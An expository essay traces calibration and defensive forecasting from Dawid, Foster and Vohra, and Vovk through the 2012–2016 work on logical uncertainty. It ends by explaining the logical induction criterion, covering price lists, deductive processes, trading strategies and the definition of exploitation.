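The statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* considers a requirement stricter than an accurate average. It should have rained on about 30% of the days when the forecast chance of rain was close to 30%, and the same should hold for every other forecast that comes up often. A forecaster who meets this requirement is calibrated.

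A calibrated forecaster may still be nearly useless. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days when the second says 50%, but their average squared errors are 0 and 0.25.

In 1985 David Oakes showed that no fixed rule for making forecasts is calibrated on every sequence, and Dawid gave a short construction in a published comment on Oakes's paper. In Dawid's construction, Reality looks at the forecast and then does this:

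y<sub>n</sub> = 1 if p<sub>n</sub> < 0.5, and y<sub>n</sub> = 0 otherwise

It rains after every forecast below 50% and stays dry after every forecast of 50% or more. Skeptic can profit by buying one share for each dollar he has when the price is below 50 cents, and selling one for each dollar he has otherwise. His capital grows by at least half each round, so $1 becomes more than $3,300 after 20 rounds. If Forecaster's rule is a computer program, a second program can run it and predict every outcome correctly, but the second program would fail on a sequence built in the same way from its own forecasts.

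Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, avoided this problem by letting Forecaster randomise. Reality has to choose the outcome before seeing which forecast he has drawn. Suppose Forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide between 49% and 51%. Reality can no longer arrange for rain after every 49% and dry weather after every 51%, so over many days it will rain about equally often after both. Reality could still make it rain every day, but Forecaster would see this and raise his forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved that a suitable randomised rule is calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, with probability 1.

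*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) makes a similar use of chance for programs that predict one another. It studies an idealised device that a program can consult to learn whether another program will output 1 with probability above some threshold. Because both programs may consult the device, a fixed answer could contradict itself, so the device may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

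Randomising has a practical drawback for forecasters. Reality must not see the forecast before acting, which makes it hard to announce a forecast in public. Kakade and Foster (2004), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, kept the forecasts public and deterministic, and weakened the test instead. They measured the average error

(1/T) Σ w(p<sub>t</sub>)(y<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>)

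where w is a function that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1. The ordinary test for forecasts near 30% gives weight 1 to forecasts within some distance of 30% and weight 0 to all others, so the weight jumps at the edges. Kakade and Foster allowed only functions without jumps, whose slope stays below some finite limit. They proved that one deterministic rule makes the average error tend to zero for every such function and every sequence.

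Dawid's construction shows that, under this concession, a test can miss a large fault in the forecasts. Suppose the forecasts alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%, with rain after the first and dry weather after the second. Each forecast is off by about 0.5. Suppose also that a test gives weight 1 to forecasts up to 49% and weight 0 to forecasts from 51%, with the weight falling evenly in between. The two forecasts get weights of 0.505 and 0.495, and their errors have opposite signs, so the average weighted error is only about 0.0025. A test with a sharp cutoff at 50% would have caught the fault, but an observer who can read forecasts only to limited precision could not apply it.

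Anyone who wants calibration in the ordinary sense can add the randomness privately. If the public forecast is 0.8606, Kakade and Foster suggest that an observer use 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise, which still averages 0.8606. In the long run, the observer's forecasts will almost certainly have only a small calibration error.

### Defensive forecasting for one event

Vovk and his colleagues turned this use of continuity into a general method. They changed the order of play so that Skeptic first announces a function S(p), the number of shares he would buy at each possible price p. Forecaster sees this function and then sets the price. Skeptic's gain is S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

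If S is continuous, Forecaster can always choose a price at which Skeptic cannot gain. There are three cases:

- If S(p) = 0 for some price, Forecaster chooses it. Skeptic makes no bet, so he gains nothing.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, Forecaster sets the price at $1. Skeptic pays $1 for shares that can never be worth more, and he loses his money if the event fails to happen.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, Forecaster sets the price at 0. Skeptic gives shares away and owes $1 on each if the event happens.

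These are the only possibilities, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero at some price between them. For example, if S(p) = 3 − 5p, Skeptic would take three shares if they were free and sell two at $1. He makes no trade at 60 cents, so Forecaster announces 60%. If S(p) = 1 + p, Skeptic buys at any price, and Forecaster announces 100%, a price of $1.

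The argument fails if Skeptic's order can jump as the price changes. Suppose he buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, which is the strategy that exploits Dawid's sequence. His order is never zero, and at any price one of the two outcomes gains him at least 50 cents. If his order must instead change continuously with the price, say by following S(p) = 100(0.5 − p) between 49 and 51 cents, he makes no bet at exactly 50 cents, so Forecaster loses nothing by choosing that price.

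Forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the event to do this. In their tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) describe a short search procedure. Forecaster first checks whether a price of $0 or $1 will do. If neither does, Skeptic would buy at $0 and sell at $1, so Forecaster tries 50 cents, keeps the half of the range in which Skeptic switches from buying to selling, and repeats. Ten steps narrow the range to less than a tenth of a cent. He doesn't need the exact price, because small errors hardly affect the guarantees. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the essential idea to Leonid Levin and later rediscoveries to Kakade and Foster and to Takemura and his colleagues.

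Skeptic can play many strategies at once. Suppose he divides his dollar among a hundred accounts of one cent, each of which follows its own continuous strategy and may not go into debt. The sum of their orders is also continuous, so Forecaster can keep the total capital at or below $1. Since no account is ever negative, none can hold more than $1, and no strategy can multiply its money by more than 100. The same reasoning covers an infinite list of strategies if their starting amounts add up to $1. Vovk and colleagues used such mixtures, with different accounts covering different ranges of forecasts, to produce forecasts that pass continuous tests of calibration.

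How much this achieves depends on which strategies go into the mixture. Perdomo and Recht show that if Forecaster only needs his average forecast to match the average outcome, he can start with 0 and then repeat the previous outcome each time. After T rounds the averages differ by at most 1/T. But if dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, he is wrong every day after the first.

The forecasts look more sensible with a richer mixture. Vovk and colleagues ran their algorithm on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule that follows the proportion of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The algorithm's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but slowed near 50%, which would be a sensible forecast if the random bits had resumed.

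### What changes when the events are mathematical

Reality announces an outcome at the end of every round of these games, so Forecaster can correct his errors and Skeptic's capital is a definite sum of money. But shares in mathematical sentences may take centuries to pay out, and shares in independent sentences never will. If Skeptic pays 40 cents for a share of Goldbach's conjecture, he has neither won nor lost by the next day, and his capital depends on how the question is settled. A rule that adjusts forecasts to past results cannot do so until there are some results.

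A reasoner also has to price many sentences at once, and a trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so searching along a single line of prices is no longer enough. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Takemura extended the one-event argument in 2004 to forecasts over many possible outcomes, and the logical induction algorithm likewise relies on a fixed point.

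The games also leave out logical relations between events. On each round Reality may choose either outcome, whatever happened before. Suppose Forecaster charges 60 cents for "this program will return 0" and, on the next round, 60 cents for "this program will return 1". If Skeptic sells one share of each, he could lose 40 cents on each sale, so the rules require him to have 80 cents. But the program cannot return both values, so the two sales together are a Dutch book against Forecaster, and Skeptic needs no capital to cover them. When it is less obvious that two sentences exclude each other, Skeptic may not learn that they do until someone finds a proof, long after he has sold the shares.

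## Attempts at probabilities for unproved sentences, 2012 to 2016

Researchers working on logical uncertainty in these years could not say exactly what would count as solving it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues call this a major obstacle. A common response was to list features that a good reasoner should have and look for patterns and conflicts among them. Their paper collects seventeen such features, several of which go back to Good, Savage and Hacking.

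| Feature | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities and keep refining them |
| Coherence in the limit | The probabilities approach coherent ones as thinking time grows |
| Approximate coherence | Prices roughly respect logical relations before any proof settles the sentences |
| Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, the probability of a claim matches how often similar claims are true |
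| Calibration | About 30% of the claims priced near 30 cents are true, and likewise at other prices |
| Non-dogmatism | No probability of 0 or 1 without a disproof or a proof |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | A positive probability for the whole of any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list |
| Universal inductivity | Given enough time, predictions as good as those of Ray Solomonoff's ideal but uncomputable method |
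| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities that roughly follow Bayes' theorem |
| Introspection | A reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it |
| Self-trust | She expects her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones |
| Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against her in practice |
| Gaifman inductivity | Her belief in a universal claim approaches certainty as she sees all its instances hold |
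| Efficiency | The method is fast enough for practical use |
| Decision rationality | She spends her effort on the claims that matter for a decision |
| Answers to counterpossible questions | She can say sensibly what would follow if a theorem were false |
| Use of old evidence | A new theory gains support when it explains facts already known |

No method can have all of them.

### Certainty about universal claims

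Gaifman inductivity, a requirement Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, had to be abandoned. A program can check any single case of Goldbach's conjecture. Under Gaifman inductivity, if the conjecture is true, a reasoner's probability for it should approach 1 as she checks more and more even numbers.

This conflicts with a strict reading of non-dogmatism. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is also a universal claim with checkable cases, one for each proof, but the Peano axioms cannot prove it. A reasoner who relies on those axioms and becomes certain of their consistency therefore does so without a proof. One could allow this exception and require only that she never assign probability 0 to a true sentence.

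Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that even this is too much to ask of a computable method. Their result came out of a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the written version. If a computable method's probabilities approach 1 for every true universal claim with checkable cases and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, then they approach arbitrarily low values for some short, true sentences of the slightly more complex form "for every number there is another number such that…". The twin prime conjecture has this form, because it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes differing by 2.

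A self-referential sentence, like those in Gödel's proofs, shows how the trouble arises. If a program computes the prices, the language of arithmetic can describe them, and a sentence can refer to its own price. Let G be the sentence

"for every k and m, the price of G is below 1/k on some day after day m"

Suppose G is false. Then for some k and m, the price of G is at least 1/k on every day after day m. This is a true universal claim whose cases can each be checked, so its price approaches 1. The claim implies that G is false, so the price of G must approach 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 1/k. Therefore G is true. Its price drops below every positive amount, and since the price converges, it converges to 0. The reasoner becomes certain that a true sentence is false, though no sound theory could disprove it.

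Garrabrant and colleagues add that computability, full coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity conflict even without non-dogmatism. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, who advocated Gaifman's requirement, had defined attractive probabilities for sentences, but Sawin and Demski's work implies that no program can even approximate them. Logical induction keeps computability, coherence and non-dogmatism but gives up Gaifman inductivity. As a result, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable in the theory used, a logical inductor never becomes certain of it, however many even numbers are checked.

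### Coherence that comes too late

Demski's 2012 paper *Logical Prior Probability* showed how to get coherent probabilities from random choices. As *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the method, a process draws sentences at random and rejects any that is inconsistent with those it has already accepted. If the process runs forever, it eventually accepts either a given sentence or its negation. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process accepts it. These probabilities are coherent because each run decides every sentence consistently.

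In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) use a variant that draws random computer programs and treats each program's output as a list of sentences. A 20-bit program has about one chance in a million of being drawn first, so if it prints a single sentence, that sentence has at least that probability unless it contradicts the theory.

No program can run this process exactly, because no program can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can search for proofs of contradiction up to a certain length and raise that limit each day. Its probabilities then approach those of the ideal process.

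Coherence in the limit is useless for predicting the output of a program too slow to run, because it does not constrain prices on any particular day. A method can price "this program will return 0" and "this program will return 1" at a full dollar each, correct both prices once it has run the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

Paul Christiano's 2014 report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, takes a similar approach. Like Hacking, he applied the law about implications only to implications that had been proved. Garrabrant and colleagues criticise both for giving no guidance before an implication is proved.

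### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) instead asked for a program that produces a probability within a set time limit. They tested it on a sequence of enormous powers of 3. The first is 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 and the second is 3<sup>27</sup> = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever learn its first digit.

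Benford's law still makes a good guess possible. In many collections of numbers, a fraction log<sub>10</sub>2 of them, or about 30.1%, begin with a 1. Powers of 3 provably follow this law, and six of the first twenty begin with a 1. A program passes the Benford test if its probability for "the nth number in this sequence begins with a 1" approaches log<sub>10</sub>2 as n grows.

Anyone can pass by writing 0.301 into the program, so the general version of the test covers every sequence of provable or disprovable sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. To say what "looks like" means, the paper in effect revives von Mises's selection rules and puts a time limit on them. Let W be a selecting program k bits long, and let r be the fraction of true sentences among the first m that it selects. The sequence counts as coin-like with probability p if, for some constant c, every such W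 and every m from 3 upwards satisfy

|r − p| < c k √(log log m) / √m

Real coin tosses would almost surely stay within a bound of this kind. For a million sentences, √(log log m) / √m is about 0.0016, so the bound allows a large deviation only if W is long and complicated. The claim that the powers of 3 qualify is a natural assumption.

Savage's idea of matching the rate among similar claims had left open which claims count as similar. The 2015 algorithm settles this through a kind of debate over each candidate probability. An objector names a group of sentences that includes the one in question, and a defender answers with another such group. The algorithm then computes the fraction of true sentences among those in both groups that it has managed to settle. The candidate does badly if it is far from this fraction, especially over many cases, or if the defender needed a long program to describe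 a suitable group. The algorithm chooses the candidate that does best against the strongest objection to it.

Suppose the sentences in even positions are all true, those in odd positions are all false, and the next sentence is in an even position. If the proposer says its probability is 50%, they can cite the whole sequence, but the objector can reply with the even positions, where 100% of the sentences are true. If the proposer says 100%, no objection works, because they can always reply with the even positions.

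Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this algorithm passes the general test. The algorithm considers each sentence only once. To see what it would conclude with more time, they added pairs of negations to a sentence, which moves it further down the list without changing its meaning. For a theorem, the resulting probabilities approach 1. They did not know whether the probabilities for an independent sentence converge, and they ended the paper by asking whether any program could both pass the test and converge to coherent probabilities.

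### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* approached the problem from the side of logical relations. It calls a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can print the nth sentence by a time polynomial in n. Writing P<sub>n</sub> for the prices on day n, the definition has three conditions:

1. The price of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … is quickly computable and each sentence provably implies the next, then P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) converges.
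3. If φ<sub>n</sub>, ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> come from quickly computable sequences, and for every n the theory proves that exactly one of the three is true, then P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) + P<sub>n</sub>(ψ<sub>n</sub>) + P<sub>n</sub>(χ<sub>n</sub>) approaches 1.

Most of the strength is in the condition on sums. Suppose φ<sub>n</sub> and ψ<sub>n</sub> are provably equivalent for every n, and write ⊥ for a contradiction. Exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, not-φ<sub>n</sub> and ⊥ is true, and exactly one of ψ<sub>n</sub>, not-φ<sub>n</sub> and ⊥ is true. Both sums approach 1, and subtracting one from the other gives

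P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) − P<sub>n</sub>(ψ<sub>n</sub>) → 0

The two prices converge by day n even if the length of the shortest proof of equivalence grows faster than exponentially with n. If a fast program prints one theorem a day, the theorems' prices on the days they are printed approach $1, however long the proofs are. A sequence may also repeat one sentence forever, and applying the conditions to such sequences shows that the prices are coherent in the limit.

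The variant of Demski's method satisfies all this. On day n it draws 2<sup>n</sup> random programs, runs each for up to 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and searches proofs of length up to 2<sup>n</sup> for contradictions. As the number of draws grows, the method becomes almost certain to draw the program that prints the theorems. That program never contradicts the theory, and the search eventually eliminates the earlier draws that do.

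But Garrabrant and colleagues saw no reason to expect this definition to produce a probability of 10% for "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is a 7", and did not know how to reconcile it with the Benford framework. In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that the two halves of the problem had separate solutions, but that a single set of methods for both had yet to be found.

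The Benford algorithm bases each sentence's probability on how often sentences in a suitable group have proved true, without comparing that probability with those of related sentences. Demski's method builds in the logical relations, but its probability for the claim that a distant digit is a 7 depends on how short the programs are that print the claim or something incompatible with it, and not on how often 7 appears. Changing that probability to 10% would also require changing the probability of every "and", "or" and "if" sentence containing the claim.

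### Forecasts with unbounded delays

The other April paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), studies how to learn about large calculations from smaller ones. A forecaster predicts a sequence of outcomes, with no limit on how long it may have to wait to learn each one. The paper mostly treats the outcomes as random so that they have well-defined correct probabilities.

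The usual measure of success in such problems is regret, a forecaster's total loss minus that of the best rival on a list. The goal is for the average regret per prediction to tend to zero. With unbounded delays, it can fail to do so even for a forecaster who always gives the best possible probability.

The paper's example uses fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they make all their predictions about a coin before they see how it landed. With squared error as the loss, a forecaster who always says 50% loses 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who always says 100% for heads loses nothing per prediction when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails, and a rival gambler always says 100% for tails. After four coins there have been 1,111 predictions, and the forecaster who says 50% has lost about 278. The gambler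 who was right about the fourth coin has lost at most 111, and the other has lost at least 1,000.

So after every coin, one of the two gamblers is ahead by at least 0.15 per prediction. They can recover all their losses with one lucky toss, like someone who doubles the stake after each loss. A forecaster could keep regret low only by leaning toward the correct outcome of every coin, which is impossible with fair coins. Giving later predictions less weight fixes this example, but the problem returns if the coins are repeated even more often.

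The paper's algorithm, EvOp, fixes this by counting each coin at most once. It compares two forecasters on a prediction where they clearly disagree, then waits to learn the outcome before moving on to another disagreement. Over a hundred coins, the sensible forecaster now has a total loss of 25 and each gambler about 50, and the lucky streaks no longer matter. EvOp compares each forecaster with every rival, adjusts slightly for their places on the list, and copies the forecaster whose worst result is best. If some forecaster is optimal on part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to that forecaster's.

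This guarantee holds only if a forecaster is exactly optimal and each of its predictions eventually gets an answer, so it doesn't cover independent sentences. Comparisons may be so rare that convergence takes an extremely long time, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that calling their bounds weak would be an understatement. They also had no reason to think that EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its negation would add to about 1.

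### A market of Kelly bettors

MIRI announced logical induction in September 2016 in *New paper*, which presents it as Garrabrant's answer to the problem left open that spring. *Logical Induction* acknowledges a model in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) for the idea of treating beliefs as market prices.

A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of his wealth that would make it grow fastest in the long run if his beliefs were right. If he gives an event probability p and a share costs q, he spends (p − q)/(1 − q) of his wealth on shares when p is above q, and stakes (q − p)/q of it against the event when p is below q. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that if all traders bet this way, purchases and sales balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

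Suppose two traders have 50 cents each and assign an event probabilities of 80% and 40%. A share that pays $1 if the event happens is priced at 60 cents. The first trader spends half his money on shares, and the second bets a third of his against the event. If the event happens, the first has about 67 cents and the second about 33. If they again assign 80% and 40% to the next event, its price will be about 67 cents, because the better forecaster now has more influence on the price.

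An event that happens multiplies a trader's wealth by p/q, and one that doesn't happen multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). If his share of the wealth were the probability that he is the right expert to trust, Bayes' theorem would revise it by the same factors. These updates also limit how much worse the market can do than any one trader. If a forecast that gave probability x to what happened has a loss of ln(1/x), the market's total loss exceeds that of a trader who began with a fraction w of the wealth by at most ln(1/w). For a hundred traders who start with equal wealth, this limit is about 4.6, whatever the events and however long the market runs.

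The market has this guarantee because every bet pays out before the next round, so wealth keeps moving to the traders who were right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as extending the idea to a market where traders can bet on any sentence of a formal language, and where many bets never pay out.

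## The 2016 criterion: markets, traders and exploitation

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. Most of the criterion's content is in the definitions of its terms, especially "exploits".

### Price lists and published proofs

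A pricing gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. The prices are fractions, and a program must be able to compute them. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day:

P = (P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub>, …)

If P<sub>n</sub>(φ) = 0.75, a share of φ costs 75 cents on day n, which we read as a probability of 75%. The definition does not directly require prices to obey the laws of probability. A market may charge 90 cents for φ and 90 cents for not-φ, and it fails the criterion only if a polynomial-time trader can exploit it. The program that computes the prices can take any amount of time, since the polynomial time limit applies only to the traders.

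Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. They ask her to write her probabilities down because it is hard to separate what the reasoner knows from what she could work out. Her probability for a sentence today is the number in that sentence's cell in today's column.

The deductive process supplies the proofs. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each of which contains the one before:

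D<sub>1</sub> ⊆ D<sub>2</sub> ⊆ D<sub>3</sub> ⊆ …

D<sub>n</sub> can be pictured as the list of theorems on day n in a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the paper's standard example, D<sub>n</sub> is every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner may consult the database, but a good reasoner will price many theorems near $1 long before they appear there.

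A world W assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that, for example, W(not-φ) = 1 − W(φ). The paper writes PC(D<sub>n</sub>) for the set of these worlds, where PC stands for "propositionally consistent".

This is a weak test, because the rules for "and", "or" and "not" involve neither numbers nor the meaning of "for every". Until the database contains something relevant, there are plausible worlds in which Goldbach's conjecture is true and "4 is the sum of two primes" is false. These worlds are ruled out once the database lists the theorem that 4 is the sum of two primes. Logicians usually reserve "world" for consistent assignments, but Garrabrant and colleagues use it for all assignments, because a reasoner with limited time can't tell which ones are inconsistent.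 For any finite list of sentences, though, a program can write out the combinations of true and false and cross off those that break a rule or conflict with D<sub>n</sub>.

The set of plausible worlds can only shrink as theorems accumulate. If D<sub>∞</sub> is everything the process ever publishes, the process is complete for a theory Γ when

PC(D<sub>∞</sub>) = PC(Γ)

It therefore eventually rules out exactly the worlds that are inconsistent with Γ. An independent sentence is true in some of the worlds that are never ruled out and false in the rest.

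### Orders and trading strategies

The paper illustrates an order with a trader who understands simple arithmetic and thinks the market is too sure of Goldbach's conjecture:

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | $3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | −$0.98 |
| Total | | | $2.47 |

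If φ, ψ and χ stand for the three sentences, the books record this trade as cash plus shares:

−2.47 + 4φ − 3ψ − χ

To find its value in a world, we replace each letter by 1 or 0. The second sentence is the negation of the first, so exactly one of them is true in any plausible world, and four cases remain:

| 1 + 1 = 2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | $0.53 |
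| true | false | $1.53 |
| false | true | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$5.47 |

Once the database contains "1 + 1 = 2", only the first two cases are plausible, and the trader has a profit whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false.

If we instead replace each letter by its price that day, we get −2.47 + 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 0. Every trade comes to zero at that day's prices, because the cash term is minus the cost of the shares. Likewise, in Ville's game, a bet at the stated probabilities left the gambler's expected capital unchanged. A trader gains only when prices move later or when a new theorem rules out the worlds in which the trade loses.

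A trading strategy is an order in which formulas take the place of fixed numbers of shares. Write φ*<sup>n</sup> for the price of φ on day n. Then (φ − φ*<sup>n</sup>) means "buy one share of φ at today's price", and a strategy for day n has the form

T = ξ<sub>1</sub>·(φ<sub>1</sub> − φ<sub>1</sub>*<sup>n</sup>) + … + ξ<sub>k</sub>·(φ<sub>k</sub> − φ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>n</sup>)

Each ξ is a formula for a number of shares, built from fractions and the prices of any sentences on days through day n. The formula can use addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by the larger of 1 and another number. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in a price can't make the order jump, which lets the algorithm find stable prices.

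For example, the formula max(0, φ*<sup>6</sup> − ψ*<sup>7</sup>) compares the price of φ on day 6 with the price of ψ on day 7. If the prices were 50 and 20 cents, the result is 0.3 of a share. If φ was cheaper, the result is zero.

Another of the paper's strategies compares the prices of φ and not-not-φ on day 5. It buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares of each equal to the price difference in dollars. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 50. The strategy buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of not-not-φ for 5 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payoffs cancel, leaving a gain of one cent. A price difference of d dollars gives a gain of d² dollars. If the prices stay 10 cents apart, repeating the trade every day gains a cent a day, and the total grows without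 limit.

A trader is a sequence of strategies (T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, T<sub>3</sub>, …), one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, writes out T<sub>n</sub> in time polynomial in n. The program writes formulas whose values depend on the market's prices, so an efficient trader can respond to prices that would take it far too long to compute.

### Limited risk and unlimited gain

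To find a trader's net worth on day n in a world W, we add up the value in W of every trade so far. An August 2016 draft by Garrabrant and colleagues writes this out as a sum over days and sentences. With s<sub>i</sub>(φ) for the number of shares of φ bought on day i, negative for a sale, it is

N<sub>n</sub>(W) = Σ<sub>i≤n</sub> Σ<sub>φ</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(φ)·[W(φ) − P<sub>i</sub>(φ)]

Now collect the values of N<sub>n</sub>(W) for every day n and every world W that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if this collection is bounded below but not above:

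- for some number b, N<sub>n</sub>(W) ≥ −b for every n and every W in PC(D<sub>n</sub>);
- for every number c, N<sub>n</sub>(W) > c for some n and some W in PC(D<sub>n</sub>).

The lower bound limits the trader's risk. The amount b can be any finite sum, and the trader need not know it in advance, but a single b must cover the trader's losses in every plausible world on every day.

To exploit the market, a trader must also have no upper limit on its net worth across all days and plausible worlds. For any sum, there must be a day when its net worth exceeds that sum in at least one plausible world. The world may differ for each sum, and the net worth may fall between those days. A trader whose net worth reaches a million dollars but never exceeds it in any plausible world does not exploit the market.

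The paper's first example is a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader who buys one share daily. Suppose the sentence enters the database on day 10. On day 9 the trader has nine shares that cost $4.50, so its net worth is $4.50 in some plausible worlds and −$4.50 in others. On day 10 it buys a tenth share, and worlds where the sentence is false are no longer plausible, so its net worth is $5 in every remaining world. By day 100 it is $50. Across all days and plausible worlds, the trader's net worth never goes below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

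Suppose another trader buys a share of an independent sentence every day, also at 50 cents. On day 100 its net worth is $50 in some plausible worlds and −$50 in others, and on day 1,000 it is $500 or −$500. No proof ever rules out the worlds where it loses money. Its possible gain is unlimited, but so is its possible loss, so it doesn't exploit the market. That seems right, since 50 cents may be a reasonable price for an independent sentence.

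The lower bound also forces traders to be patient. Suppose the price of "the digit of pi at position 2<sup>n</sup> is a 7" is always 5 cents on day n, and the database settles that sentence on day 2<sup>n</sup>. By day 1,000, a trader who buys one share every day has bought 1,000 shares, but the database has settled only nine of them. The other 991 cost $49.55, and unless theorems already connect them, they are all worthless in some plausible world. The possible loss keeps growing, even though the shares are underpriced.

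A trader who waits for each share to settle before buying the next never has more than 5 cents at stake. If a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, it gains an average of 5 cents a share, and its net worth grows without limit. But its first five purchases are on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the sixth is on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. This still counts as exploitation because the definition doesn't limit how long the gains can take.

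A trader's risk is judged by the worst plausible world and its gain by the best, so it can exploit a market without ever being sure of a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader with $1 to spend on shares of an independent sentence. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. A real trader would need a continuous version of this rule. However many shares it buys, it spends less than $1 in total. If the price keeps falling toward zero, the number of shares grows without limit, and so does their value in the worlds where the sentence is true. These worlds always remain plausible, so a logical inductor cannot let the price of an independent sentence fall to zero.

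### Shares that never pay out

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce exploitation by imagining a person behind the market who must pay $1 for each share when its sentence enters the database. Judging traders by their cash in this way would be simpler, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the analogy incomplete.

Cash is an especially misleading measure for independent sentences. A trader could sell one share of an independent sentence every day at 50 cents and never have to pay out, because the sentence never enters the database. It would have $50 after 100 days and $500 after 1,000. If only cash counted, it would exploit any market that gave the sentence a steady positive price, so the only safe long-run price would be zero, both for the sentence and for its negation. Net worth in plausible worlds includes the trader's debts, so on day 100 it is −$50 in the worlds where the sentence is true.

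Judging by cash would also miss some real mistakes. Suppose a theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ by itself, and a trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents. The portfolio costs $5:

−5 + 10φ + 10ψ

| φ | ψ | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $20 | $15 |
| true | false | $10 | $5 |
| false | true | $10 | $5 |
| false | false | $0 | −$5 |

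When "φ or ψ" enters the database, the world in the last row is no longer plausible. The shares are then worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither sentence will ever pay out. If the market keeps these prices, the trader can exploit the market by buying the same portfolio every day. The two prices add up to 50 cents when they should add up to at least a dollar, and this is a fault even if no one ever finds out which sentence is true.

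In a simpler example from the August draft, φ and not-φ each cost 40 cents and a trader buys one share of each every day. Under the draft's definition, a world could make φ and not-φ both true or both false until the deductive process ruled that world out, so the trader had to wait before the pair was certain to be worth $1. Under the final definition, exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the trader gains 20 cents a day from the start.

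### The classical test, clause by clause

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker form of the "no Dutch book" requirement, which they trace to Ramsey and to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). In their 2017 summary, they present the traders as computable bookies who set up Dutch book arguments against the reasoner.

| | Classical Dutch book | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
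| Who bets | Any bookie, however the bets are found | Traders that a polynomial-time program can write out, with continuous strategies |
| Over what time | One set of bets at one moment's prices | Trades on every day, at prices that may change |
| What counts as a loss | Any loss at all, if it occurs in every possible case | A trader's gain without limit in plausible worlds, at limited risk |
| What is possible | Every case that logic allows | Every world that fits the theorems published by that day |

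The first and last rows make the new test easier to pass. In the classical test, one 10-cent share of a false claim about a digit of pi was enough for a Dutch book. Under the criterion, a world in which the claim is true remains plausible until the database settles the question, and a single 10-cent loss wouldn't be enough to fail the test anyway. The reasoner fails only if some efficient method can keep finding such shares.

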